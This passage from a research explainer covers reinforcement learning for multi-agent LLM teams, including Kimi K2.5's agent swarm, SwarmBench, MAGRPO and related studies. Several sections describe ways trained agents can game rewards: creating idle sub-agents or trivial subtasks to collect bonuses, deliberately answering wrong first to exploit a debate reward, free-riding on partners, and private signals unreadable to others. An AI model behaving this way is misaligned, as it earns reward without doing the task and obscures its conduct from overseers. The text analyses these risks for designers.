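| GRPO, groups of 8 | 44.8% | 5.8 hours |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 50.7% | 9.6 hours |
| GRPO, groups of 8, with revised attempts | 53.5% | 7.2 hours |

Plain GRPO with eight attempts per problem made the model slightly worse. Doubling the number of attempts gave more than half of the improvement that revision did, so the model could already solve some of these problems, though rarely. Revision took less compute, but it requires a known answer, and it failed on about 60% of the problems.

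Without an answer key, a trainer can ask another model to judge each step. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a reward from such a judge worked as well as the answer key on a full set of mathematics problems but less well on the hard ones. This weakness matters because trainers most need a substitute for the answer key when problems are hard.

### What a joint task would need

None of these experiments included a second agent, so applying their results to cooperation is an inference. But a team with a shared reward stalls for the same reason as a single model, so agents that never solve a joint task by chance have to learn easier tasks first.

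Those easier tasks should probably also be impossible for one agent to solve alone. In the search for security flaws, one agent has enough steps to read two projects, so if the easy version had only two, the agent would have no reason to ask for help. It would learn to work alone, much as the graph model learned to look up a single pair. A search of three projects is too long for one agent but far easier to organise than a search of fifteen.

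An orchestrator trained only on searches that need two agents might also learn to start exactly one helper every time, like the model that always stopped after two branches. Varying the number of projects, so that some searches need two agents and others need three or four, would make this habit less rewarding.

Hints could also help here. If an instruction to divide the work made two independent agents try the cooperative action 30% of the time instead of 5%, the share of groups of 16 attempts with at least one joint success would rise from 4% to 78%. Pairing a learner with a partner that always cooperates would raise that share to 56%, even if the learner still tried the action 5% of the time. The designer would later have to withdraw the instruction or vary the partner, and check that the agents still cooperate.

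Partial credit needs more care here than in a programming puzzle, because a lone agent could earn a reward for each flaw it finds. Rewarding a handover only when the partner uses it to make progress would prevent this and avoid rewarding useless messages.

A designer can check for a stall before training by sampling the joint task many times. Even 128 failures in a row on one task do not prove that learning will stall, since the success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, nearly a third of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. Failure across hundreds of similar tasks, as in the Manufactoria puzzles, is a much stronger sign that the agents need an easier starting point. If the tasks are impossible, an easier starting point will not help, and agents can earn reward only through cheating or a scoring error.

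## Training one model to delegate

In the puzzle experiments, one model worked alone. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has trained a model called Kimi K2.5 on tasks that are too long for one agent and let it divide them among several agents. The model can work by itself or as the orchestrator of what Moonshot calls an agent swarm. The company's Kimi Team describes the training in a technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026).

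Zhang (2026) reviewed 84 papers and systems in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and found no other company that had disclosed training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also run agents in parallel, but by May 2026 neither company had said whether it trained its models to coordinate them.

In swarm mode, the orchestrator has two extra tools. One creates a sub-agent with a name and a written role, and the other assigns that sub-agent a task. Each sub-agent works in its own context, can search and browse the web, and sends back a single message when it finishes. The orchestrator can also search and browse, so it is free to do the whole task itself. According to the announcement on Kimi's website, a swarm can include up to 100 sub-agents and make up to 1,500 tool calls.

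### Why only the orchestrator learns

Training changes only the orchestrator's parameters. The sub-agents run on frozen versions of the model, saved partway through its development. The training procedure treats their messages as text the orchestrator reads and responds to, much like a web page.

Moonshot's main reason for freezing the sub-agents is credit assignment. Suppose five sub-agents each search three software projects for flaws. One reports a flaw that doesn't exist, but the orchestrator notices the mistake and delivers a correct list. If all six agents learned from a shared reward, training would reinforce the behaviour that led to the false report as well as the good work. After a failed search, it would discourage the behaviour of sub-agents that had done their part well. When the sub-agents are frozen, training can change only what the orchestrator does, such as how it divides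 the projects, how it words each assignment and whether it checks the reports. *Kimi K2.5* also cites the instability of training the orchestrator and sub-agents at the same time.

Freezing the sub-agents also removes most of the obstacles found in the stag hunt. A frozen sub-agent attempts whatever task it receives, so the orchestrator doesn't risk being left without a partner. The sub-agent can't learn to free-ride, because it isn't being trained. The orchestrator still has to learn how to delegate, but it can do so without another agent having to learn a matching behavior at the same time.

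The orchestrator therefore learns a narrower skill than cooperation between equals, closer to using a tool that follows instructions. The sub-agents do not learn to write clearer reports or to question a bad assignment. Training several models together could teach them this, but it would bring back the problems Moonshot avoided.

An orchestrator that succeeded with a swarm might also have succeeded alone, so it remains somewhat unclear how much credit delegation deserves. Zhang points out that if the orchestrator always made the same choice, there is no way to tell from those runs what reward the other choice would have earned. Moonshot's procedure, like GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task, so the orchestrator can learn whether delegating is better than working alone only while some attempts delegate and others do not.

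### Tasks that outlast one agent's budget

Moonshot generated training tasks meant to strain an agent that works one step at a time. Some require a wide search for information from many independent sources. Others require a deep search, with several lines of reasoning that are combined only at the end. Others are modelled on real work, such as analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. *Kimi K2.5* describes these tasks as difficult to complete in sequence within fixed limits on reasoning steps and tool calls, but does not give a single agent's success rate on them. A single agent may therefore still be able to solve some of them within those limits.

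The training prompts do not tell the model to work in parallel. Moonshot relied instead on tasks that favour parallel work. But in the settings Moonshot published for its tests, the description of the tool for assigning tasks advises launching several agents at once whenever possible. If the orchestrator saw the same description during training, it always had a hint to delegate.

In a published demonstration, the model had to analyse 32 video files, totalling 24 hours of a recorded computer game, and build a web page about them. It created a sub-agent for each file. But its written reasoning refers to a similar hint, an instruction file that told it to use parallel sub-agents for large videos, so this example does not show the model deciding to delegate without being told.

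Moonshot also changed how it counted steps. An ordinary limit counts every step by every agent, so dividing a search saves nothing. Moonshot instead limits critical steps, which measure how long the work takes when sub-agents run at the same time:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

Here t is a stage of the task, S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in that stage, and S_sub,i,t is the number taken by sub-agent i. Of the sub-agents in each stage, only the one that takes the most steps counts. The table applies the formula to a task that needs thirty searches. Whenever the orchestrator delegates, it takes one step to create the sub-agents and one to assign the work.

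| Arrangement | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does all thirty searches | 30 | 30 |
| Five sub-agents do six searches each | 32 | 8 |
| One sub-agent does all thirty | 32 | 32 |
| One sub-agent does 22 and four do two each | 32 | 24 |
| Fifteen sub-agents do six each, so that each search happens three times | 92 | 8 |

With a limit of 15 critical steps, an agent working alone cannot finish, but five sub-agents with equal shares can. Handing everything to one sub-agent is worse than working alone, and an uneven split loses most of the advantage of working in parallel. On Kimi's website, Moonshot calls the limit on critical steps a computational bottleneck that makes working in sequence impractical. The difficulty therefore comes partly from Moonshot's decision to limit time but not total work.

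The last row of the table shows a weakness of this measure. Doing every search three times nearly triples the total work but adds no critical steps. Repetition can be a useful check, but this measure gives the orchestrator no reason to avoid it when it is useless.

### Rewards for delegating

Moonshot did not rely on hard tasks alone. In *Kimi K2.5*, the orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

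The first term, r_perf, measures how well the orchestrator completed the task. The second, r_parallel, rewards it for creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of these two bonuses.

The bonus for creating sub-agents is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on working alone even though it could delegate. Kimi's announcement describes this as a common failure. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to divide work may do worse with sub-agents than without them, so training on task results alone would discourage delegation before the orchestrator learned to do it well.

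An orchestrator could game this bonus by creating many sub-agents, giving them nothing useful to do and solving the task itself. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and uses the bonus for completed subtasks to discourage it.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how the terms interact. An orchestrator working alone succeeds 20% of the time. One that divides the work succeeds 10% of the time early in training and 60% after practice. Success is worth 1, and each bonus is worth 0.2.

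| Strategy | Early, task reward only | Early, with bonus for creating sub-agents | Early, with both bonuses | After practice, task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Create idle sub-agents, then work alone | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Divide the work | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With only the task reward, dividing the work earns the least early in training, so the model learns not to do it, a failure called serial collapse. If the bonus for creating sub-agents is added, the model earns the most by creating idle ones. With both bonuses, really dividing the work earns the most, and after enough practice it still does without any bonus.

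Moonshot therefore reduces both weights to zero during training, so that by the end only the task result counts. Tang and colleagues used a similar remedy in the stag hunt, where agents first learned under altered payoffs. If the bonuses disappear before the orchestrator succeeds more often by dividing the work than by working alone, it may go back to working alone. Zhang lists this serial collapse as a risk while the bonuses fade and recommends reducing them gradually.

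The completion bonus can also fail, because an orchestrator might give its sub-agents trivial subtasks that they are sure to finish, then do the real work itself. If those subtasks counted as completed, the orchestrator in the example would earn 0.6 with both bonuses, more than the 0.5 for real division. Removing the bonuses ends the reward for such tricks, but an orchestrator that had spent early training on them would have had little practice at dividing work.

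The bonus for creating sub-agents also helps when learning stalls. Suppose eight attempts at a task all fail, but one of them creates sub-agents. With only a task reward, every attempt gets 0, so training doesn't change the model. With a bonus of 0.2, the mean reward is 0.025, so the attempt that delegated gets an advantage of +0.175 and each of the others gets −0.025. Training then makes delegation more common before it has ever led to a success.

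Moonshot subtracts the group's mean reward but, unlike standard GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. A small bonus therefore has a small effect compared with success, which earns a reward of 1.

Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for finishing faster than an agent working in sequence, but Moonshot defines it as a reward for creating sub-agents. Moonshot's version is easier to game because an orchestrator can create sub-agents without saving any time, which explains why Moonshot also needed the completion bonus.

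### Better work or more computation

Moonshot tested the swarm on two public benchmarks and one of its own. BrowseComp consists of hard questions that require persistent web research. WideSearch tasks require finding many separate facts, and the score combines how many the system finds with how many of its entries are right. Moonshot designed its in-house test to reward splitting work into parallel tasks. The figures are Moonshot's own, from *Kimi K2.5*.

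| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 swarm | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% | 6.3 |
| In-house test | 41.6% | 58.3% | 16.7 |

The BrowseComp comparison puts the lone agent at a disadvantage. Moonshot counted a question as failed if the agent filled its 256,000-token context before it had an answer. The agent scored 74.9% when Moonshot let it discard its history and continue. The swarm's lead over this agent is only 3.5 points, and each score comes from a single run.

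Moonshot argues that a swarm manages context better because the orchestrator keeps its plan and the sub-agents' main findings instead of discarding its history. But a single agent gained 14.3 points on BrowseComp just by clearing its context.

The swarm could also do far more work than the lone agent. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each sub-agent 100, so ten sub-agents could take 1,000 steps between them. Moonshot does not report how many tokens or steps the swarm and the lone agent used in total, so it is unclear how much of the swarm's advantage came from better organisation and how much from more computation. Zhang makes the same objection to the field in general. If a test measures only success, an orchestrator that starts more sub-agents looks the same as one that coordinates them better.

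The evidence that the swarm saves time is clearer. On WideSearch, it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the lone agent, and the advantage grew as the target score rose from 30% to 70%. This may justify the extra computation for a user waiting for an answer. But Kimi's announcement describes the saving as a reduction in critical steps, which don't measure the swarm's total work.

A stronger single model can also get much of the gain. In Moonshot's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.2% on WideSearch without a swarm, above K2.5 alone and 2.8 points below K2.5's swarm. Comparing teams with single agents at equal cost would better show whether delegation itself helps.

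Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how much the training helped, because it compares a trained orchestrator that has sub-agents with the same model working alone. Measuring the effect of training would require testing an untrained orchestrator with the same tools and sub-agents. The orchestrator did become more accurate on its training tasks during training, and the number of agents working in parallel rose too. It may have learned to divide work better, or simply to use more sub-agents.

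### Tests with unfamiliar sub-agents

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Moonshot, tested K2.5 and nine other models as orchestrators under different conditions from Moonshot's. The 400 problems were of eight kinds, including downloading files, finding the cause of a software failure, exploring a map for treasure and writing a long survey article. Every orchestrator chose its sub-agents from the same pool of other models. It could not use tools or answer a problem itself, and it could see only part of the information its sub-agents needed.

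| Orchestrator | Average score | File downloads | Failure diagnosis | Treasure hunt | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.49 | 87.84 | 10.00 | 10.33 | 38.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.51 | 61.50 | 5.50 | 2.38 | 31.67 |
| Qwen3.5-397b | 40.62 | 67.13 | 7.05 | 0.79 | 35.20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.81 | 36.48 | 8.82 | 8.33 | 12.05 |

K2.5 had the ninth-best average of the ten. It ranked second on failure diagnosis and the treasure hunt, which Gao and colleagues chose to test how well an orchestrator selects and instructs sub-agents. It did badly on file downloads and wide search, although Moonshot had used both kinds of task in training.

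The unfamiliar set-up may be part of the explanation. Moonshot trained K2.5 to direct versions of itself and allowed it to search at any point. An agent that learns with one kind of partner may do worse with another, as the Overcooked experiments showed. The wide-search score is also not comparable with Moonshot's 79.0%, because the sub-agents and the rules differ. Still, training in Moonshot's swarm did not make K2.5 a good orchestrator in general.

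Gao and colleagues also measured how many sub-agents ran at once and how much time this saved compared with running them in sequence. K2.5 ran the most at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. We would expect this if training had taught K2.5 to start sub-agents more thoroughly than to divide work. The test cannot show whether Moonshot's bonuses caused the pattern, since Qwen3.5 also ran many sub-agents at once.

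A language model scored each orchestrator on how well it divided the task, instructed sub-agents and combined their answers. Most orchestrators scored lowest on combining. Moonshot's bonuses reward starting sub-agents and finishing subtasks, but only the task reward depends on what the orchestrator does with the answers.

Orchestrators can also improve without further training. Gao and colleagues extracted lessons from earlier runs, including notes on what each available model was good at, and put them in the orchestrator's context. They report better results on several kinds of task. Part of delegating well is apparently knowing the particular helpers, and a developer can supply that knowledge as text.

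### Training without a bonus for delegation

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) later trained an orchestrator without rewarding it for creating sub-agents. The orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, divides it into subtasks, assigns each to an agent and notes which subtasks depend on others. Independent subtasks run in parallel. After seeing the results, the orchestrator sets another goal or gives its answer. As in Moonshot's method, only the orchestrator learns.

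To estimate what another choice would have earned, Liu and colleagues return to one of the orchestrator's decisions in an attempt and generate new continuations from there. All versions share the same history up to that decision, so a difference in their results is better evidence about it than a difference between two unrelated attempts. Luck still affects the results, because the sub-agents may behave differently each time.

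The orchestrator gets separate rewards for performance, low cost and plans that the system can carry out. The performance reward depends on how many continuations from a decision succeed. If k of n succeed, it is

R = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1),

where B is the beta function. This is the estimated probability that the decision has a higher success rate than one whose n continuations all failed. With four continuations, the reward is 0.50 if none succeeds, 0.78 if one does, 0.92 if two do and almost 1 if all four do. The first success therefore counts for the most, which suits tasks where successes are rare.

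If every continuation fails, however, every decision gets 0.50. The procedure compares decisions with one another, so the performance reward then gives no signal, much as in GRPO. The cost reward still differs between decisions, so on a task that is never solved, this method would train the orchestrator only to reduce cost, which could mean using fewer sub-agents.

Liu and colleagues report that their orchestrator outperformed the other methods they compared on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, tasks in simulated environments and web research. It beat the strongest competitor by 0.7 to 3.8 points and scored 1.16 to 1.59 times as high on their measure of efficiency, which takes cost into account. The orchestrator could also use agents introduced only during testing, choosing them by written profiles of their abilities, costs and tools.

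These results show that an orchestrator can learn to delegate better without a bonus for parallel work, but not that it would have started to delegate by itself, because every subtask in this system goes to another agent. Liu and colleagues prevented serial collapse through the system's design, whereas Moonshot used a reward.

### Whether difficulty was enough

Moonshot's method is evidence against the hope that hard tasks alone will make agents delegate. Moonshot chose tasks that were difficult for a single agent and limited critical steps so that working in sequence was impractical, but still added a reward for creating sub-agents. It added this reward even though its model had already learned a great deal from text and its sub-agents always accepted work.

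Moonshot has not published a training run without the bonuses, so they may have been a precaution or may only have made learning faster. Zhang notes that the company has not disclosed the schedule for reducing them, or enough about its data, training settings and comparison runs for others to repeat the work. Without the schedule, the rise in parallel work during training is hard to interpret. The difficulty of the tasks was probably sustaining the rise if it continued after the bonuses ended, but the bonuses alone may have caused it if it happened mostly while they were large.

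Difficulty still mattered because, once both bonus weights reach zero, the orchestrator is rewarded for delegating only if this improves its results within the limits. On easy tasks, it could stop delegating without getting worse results. Most plausibly, the bonuses got delegation started and the difficulty made it worth keeping, but Moonshot's published results do not test either part of this explanation separately.

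The released model also provides little evidence about when an orchestrator chooses to delegate. On Kimi's website, users select swarm mode as a separate option, and in SwarmBench and E3-Orch, the orchestrator has to delegate. A better test would train four orchestrators, one for each combination of bonus or no bonus and a tight or generous step limit. After the bonus ended, all four would get a mixture of short and long tasks and be free to work alone. An orchestrator that had learned when delegation helps would do the short tasks itself and divide the long ones.

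## Training several language models together

Moonshot froze its sub-agents because it is hard to tell which of several learning agents deserves credit for a result. Other researchers have trained two or more language models together as partners despite this difficulty, mostly on mathematics, question answering and short programs, which a single model can often manage alone. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of whether training improves teamwork than of whether needing a partner produces it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed the environments used to train and test such agents and found them poorly suited to several agents at once.

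### Two programmers with one reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two 3-billion-parameter programming models to write a Python function together. One model, the helper, writes an auxiliary function, and the main model writes the required function, which can call the helper's. Both receive the problem, but they write at the same time and exchange no messages, so the main model has to predict what the helper's function will do.

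The training method, MAGRPO, is a version of GRPO for several agents. The pair makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets one joint reward. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, and training applies the same advantage to both models. The program earns reward in stages, first for defining the functions, then for being valid Python, then for passing tests. It earns a final bonus if the main function calls the helper's function, and a larger one if the main function also contains substantial logic of its own. A program that fails a stage completely gets nothing for later stages.

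The table shows the average percentage of tests passed. HumanEval is a public set of 164 programming problems. CoopHumanEval is Liu and colleagues' set of problems that divide naturally into parts. Some of these problems come from HumanEval.

| Arrangement | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 7 billion parameters | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| The same model after training | 65.6 | 66.7 |
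| Two 3-billion models, untrained | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two 3-billion models after MAGRPO | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| The same, with a second try after outside feedback | 68.4 | 75.0 |

One agent could do much of this work alone, since the larger model passed nearly two thirds of the tests. The comparison in the last row favors the pair, because only the pair saw reports of its errors before trying again. Without that feedback, the trained pair did worse than the trained single model on HumanEval but better on CoopHumanEval, so a partner seems to have helped only when the problems were easy to divide.

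Liu and colleagues also trained two smaller models to summarise Reddit posts, one briefly and the other at length. The pair got the full reward for structure only if the long summary was 1.6 to 3.2 times the length of the short one. Neither model could see the other's text, so they had to learn compatible lengths. Other parts of the reward measured shared vocabulary and counted linking words. The trained pair earned 94.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 36.7% for an untrained single model of similar total size. But one model could easily write both summaries, and the reward did not depend on their accuracy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models may game such a simple reward.

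### Debating and choosing answers

In *MARTI* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), several models debate a mathematics problem. Each gives an answer, reads the others' answers and answers again. A program checks every answer and rewards each model for its own answers, so a model can solve the problem and earn its reward without help. The other models only provide ideas and corrections.

Zhang and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote among independent answers, using four answers per problem for each. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 20.4% over three mathematics tests with voting and 19.5% with debate. After training, debate was slightly ahead, at 32.1% to 30.0%. But training also raised the average for a single agent giving one answer from 16.0% to 28.7%, so most of the gain came from the model getting better at mathematics and much less came from debate.

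The debate also needed an adjustment to the reward. If R is an agent's reward for its current answer and Q is its average reward for earlier answers, the adjusted reward is

R + α(R − Q),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. An agent that corrects a wrong answer gets more than one that repeats a right answer. The idea comes from Park, Han and colleagues (2025), who trained models to answer independently and then interact. In a test with a different 3-billion-parameter model, debate scored 45.6% with the adjustment and 36.6% without it, slightly below the 37.6% of a single trained agent giving one answer.

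An agent can game an adjustment like this if α is too large. Suppose the agent answers twice and only the second reward is adjusted. Two right answers earn 2 in total, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. If training counts the total and α is above 1, the agent earns more by deliberately getting the first answer wrong.

Another approach is to train an agent to choose among its partners' answers. In *MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), three agents each propose several solutions. A central agent picks one and tells the others its choice, with a short justification, before they try again. As in Moonshot's swarm, only the central agent learns, but here it selects answers instead of assigning work. Its reward depends on whether the chosen answer is correct and how good the justification is.

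| Llama model with 8 billion parameters | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.8% | 8.0% |
| Maestro, central agent untrained | 87.0% | 23.7% |
| Maestro, central agent trained | 89.3% | 28.5% |

A single agent could solve most of the school problems alone, and it could also propose several solutions and choose between them itself. Most of the improvement came before any training, from generating and comparing many more solutions. On the competition problems, the untrained central agent chose a correct solution only 46% of the time when one was available. Its overall accuracy of 23.7% implies that a correct solution was available about 52% of the time, so it could have gained a lot by choosing better.

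### Learning by rewriting instructions

*LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) changes the models' written instructions and leaves their parameters fixed. After each attempt, a language model acting as a critic reads everything that happened and writes separate feedback for each agent, explaining how its actions helped or hurt the team. Another step turns the feedback into suggested changes, and a final step combines the suggestions from several attempts and rewrites each agent's instructions.

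A single agent could have done the mathematics, question-answering and programming tasks in this study. Only two games required more than one agent. One was the Overcooked kitchen called Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone. The table shows average rewards in all five kitchens.

| Kitchen | Fixed instructions | Best other learning method | LangMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 73.3 | 138.5 | 148.9 |
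| Counter Circuit | 40.0 | 68.7 | 77.8 |
| Cramped Room | 126.7 | 151.1 | 171.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 140.0 | 163.8 | 184.4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 226.7 | 232.4 | 244.4 |

LangMARL doubled the reward in Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to hand things over, and nearly doubled it in Counter Circuit, where passing ingredients over a counter works better than carrying them. In the other kitchens, it raised the reward by 8% to 35%. Learning therefore helped most where handing things over was necessary or more efficient, although these two kitchens also started with the lowest rewards.

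The agents already earned 73.3 in Forced Coordination with fixed instructions, so they could cooperate from the start and only had to improve. This is consistent with the idea that tasks no single agent can solve mainly strengthen an ability that language models already have.

### Making agents need one another

A designer who wants agents to depend on one another can adjust several things. The formal model in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) includes each agent's own observations and actions, its context length, the maximum response length and the number of turns. Agents also have their own tools.

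The designer can split the information among the agents. In Pistonball, the other game in Yao and colleagues' study, a row of 10 to 20 pistons has to push a ball to the left, and each piston sees only a narrow vertical strip around itself.

Another option is to split tools or permissions between agents. *MAS-OPD* (2026) pairs a Reasoner with a Tool-User on mathematics, and a Coder with a Tester. The search system in *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has one agent write search queries, another pick out useful results and a third answer the question. Different roles do not necessarily make agents depend on each other, since a Reasoner that is good at arithmetic may not need the Tool-User. Forced Coordination is stricter, because a counter blocks each cook from part of the kitchen. In the search for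 security flaws, a designer could get a similar effect by letting one agent only read the code and another only run it.

Limits on steps or context make a task too large for one agent. Moonshot's limit on critical steps was meant to do this. A context limit constrains the agent less if it can clear its context and continue.

Finally, a task can require simultaneous action. In Pistonball, the ball gets stuck if the pistons form an uneven surface, so neighbouring pistons must move together. The pistons share one reward for the ball's progress and lose 0.1 at every step. With 20 pistons, agents with fixed instructions averaged −11.5, while LangMARL reached 22.9 and the best other method reached 14.3. With 10 pistons, LangMARL reached 37.2.

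Before training, a designer can test whether an agent needs its partner by giving the agent its normal share of the information and tools and pairing it with a partner that does nothing. If the agent still succeeds often, it does not need the partner. MAGRPO's programming task would probably fail this test, because both models see the whole problem and the main model can write the entire solution.

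A second check is to give one agent everything the team has. If that agent can do the task alone, the team's agents depended on one another only because of the designer's restrictions. Training under those restrictions may still teach useful habits, but the agents have less reason to keep those habits once the restrictions are gone.

### Varied partners instead of harder tasks

Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team got agents to cooperate without making the task hard. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In any single round, an agent earns more by defecting whatever its partner does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent has its own reward and can earn something without the other's cooperation.

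The agents were small sequence models, which choose each move by processing the whole game so far. Each game lasted 100 rounds with the same partner. In half of the games the partner was another learning agent, and in the other half it followed a fixed strategy chosen at random. Each fixed strategy was defined by five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer this from its moves.

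Weis and colleagues trained agents with varied partners without telling them who each partner was. The agents learned to cooperate with one another under two different training methods, in experiments repeated with ten random seeds. They defected when they were trained only against another learning agent, or when they had varied partners but were told at the start who each one was. Variety apparently helped because it forced the agents to infer how their partner behaved.

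Weis and colleagues explain the result in stages, and tested each one:

1. An agent that meets many fixed strategies learns to recognise its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. This makes it open to exploitation. A new agent trained against a frozen copy learned to behave so that the copy's best reply was to cooperate, while the new agent took a larger share of the reward.
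3. When two agents that had learned this exploitation trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both became more cooperative.

A task that needs two agents gives each a reason to contribute, but not necessarily to adapt to anyone except its usual partner. Training with varied partners gives an agent a reason to adapt, and an agent that adapts can leave others worse off if they defect. Tasks that need more than one agent encourage cooperation more directly when the agents already share a goal. Varied partners seem more promising when the agents' interests conflict, because an agent may still prefer to exploit a partner it needs.

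The evidence for varying partners comes from a very simple game, and the agents were not language models. The comparison without varied partners also left out an initial stage of training on recorded games, so two things changed at once for the method that used this stage. The second stage of the explanation also suggests that practice against partners that adapt but never learn can teach exploitation instead of cooperation. A natural next experiment would be to train language models on tasks that need a partner while changing the partner often.

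### Partners that stop contributing

In MAGRPO, the main model often learned to rely on itself. One problem is to return the larger of two values, which may be numbers or text. The helper's function converts only the first value from text to a number, so it crashes on some inputs. The main model's code calls this function but includes a complete solution in case it crashes. Liu and colleagues call this a fallback and point out that it makes programs more robust, since small models often write faulty code. But the main model then does nearly all the work. In other cases, the main function only passed its input to the helper's.

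Liu and colleagues tried two remedies, the extra reward for substantial logic in the main function and the CoopHumanEval problems. The trained pair passed 71.2% of tests on CoopHumanEval and 61.6% on HumanEval, while the untrained single model did about equally well on both. But the pair's cooperation score was almost the same on both, at 83.7% and 83.4%. The score may not detect the problem, because a fallback both calls the helper's function and contains substantial logic, which is what the bonus rewards. Deleting the helper's function and rerunning the tests would be a better check, since a program that still passes did not need the helper.

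An agent can also become idle even when idleness saves it no effort. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe these "lazy agents" in *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Once one agent has become competent, its partner's experiments mostly get in the way and lower the team's reward, so training discourages the partner from trying anything. To prevent this, they estimated the team's value as the sum of a separate value for each agent, and each agent used its own value to choose actions. In small grid games, this generally worked better than learning one value for the whole team.

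### Blame for a partner's mistakes

When agents share a reward, a good contribution to a failed attempt is penalized as much as a bad one. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) explains that MAGRPO updates every agent with the same team advantage. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes the same approach for GRPO, where every output by every agent in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Training in *DecArena* (2026), an environment for large teams, likewise makes decisions from the more successful team attempts more likely and those from the less successful ones less likely.

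For example, suppose a pair makes four attempts at a program and only one succeeds, earning 1. MAGRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. If the helper wrote a correct function in two of the attempts, but one of those failed because of the main model's mistake, that correct function gets −0.25, the same as the helper's two wrong ones. Correct functions still score higher on average, so the helper can learn, but it needs many attempts to separate its own mistakes from its partner's.

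GRPO also has a problem with teams. It compares attempts that start from the same prompt, but *Stronger-MAS* points out that prompts in a team differ by role and turn. If a Tester receives good code in one attempt and bad code in another, comparing the Tester's results partly measures the Coder's work.

LangMARL gives each agent separate feedback. When Yao and colleagues replaced this with a shared team reward, performance fell in both Overcooked and Pistonball. In Forced Coordination, LangMARL scored 148.9, while two methods that give the whole team joint feedback scored 104.2 and 85.3. But a method in which agents share a memory of past failures scored 138.5, so separate feedback was probably only part of LangMARL's advantage.

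Maestro applies a similar idea within one agent by training the central agent's choice separately from its justification. This method scored 28.5% on the competition problems, compared with 26.3% for ordinary GRPO, and 89.3% on school mathematics, compared with 88.7%.

However, separate rewards can create conflicts of interest. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a team earns 10 if both agents contribute, 7 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Suppose the designer gives each agent 5 when both contribute, but gives a lone contributor 1 and its partner 6. An agent then earns more by not contributing when its partner does, so the team can settle for 7 instead of 10. If both agents receive the team's total, each earns more by contributing, whether or not the other does.

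### Codes that strangers cannot read

Agents that train together can also develop signals that only they understand. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, using the card game Hanabi. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and can give only a few hints about colour or number. Agents trained with copies of themselves may use a hint about one colour to mean something unrelated, such as "discard a card", which a partner trained separately would not understand.

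Shuffling the colour names separately for each partner during training stopped codes tied to a particular colour from working. This raised the average score with separately trained partners from about 2.5 to about 15 out of 25, and agents scored almost as well as before with their usual partners.

Language models have less need to invent a code because they already share human languages, but a shared reward does not require them to use words in the ordinary way. A KL penalty for drifting from the original model should make strange messages less likely. *DecArena* includes a small one. MAGRPO's standard form omits it to let the models change more. However, its programming agents exchange no messages, and their functions have to run as valid Python. Even with a penalty, agents could give familiar words a private meaning. Changing partners during training would make this less rewarding, because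 a partner that had not learned the private meaning would misunderstand.

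## Tests of trained models: one agent against a team

Training can strengthen cooperation only on tasks where agents get more reward together than alone. Researchers can find such tasks without further training by giving trained models the same task alone and in teams. These tests measure the benefit of teamwork before the agents have practised it, so a team that does worse than a single agent might still outperform it after training.

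### Equal budgets, unequal results

The most comprehensive comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. It covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark and one way of organising the agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest of them, which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

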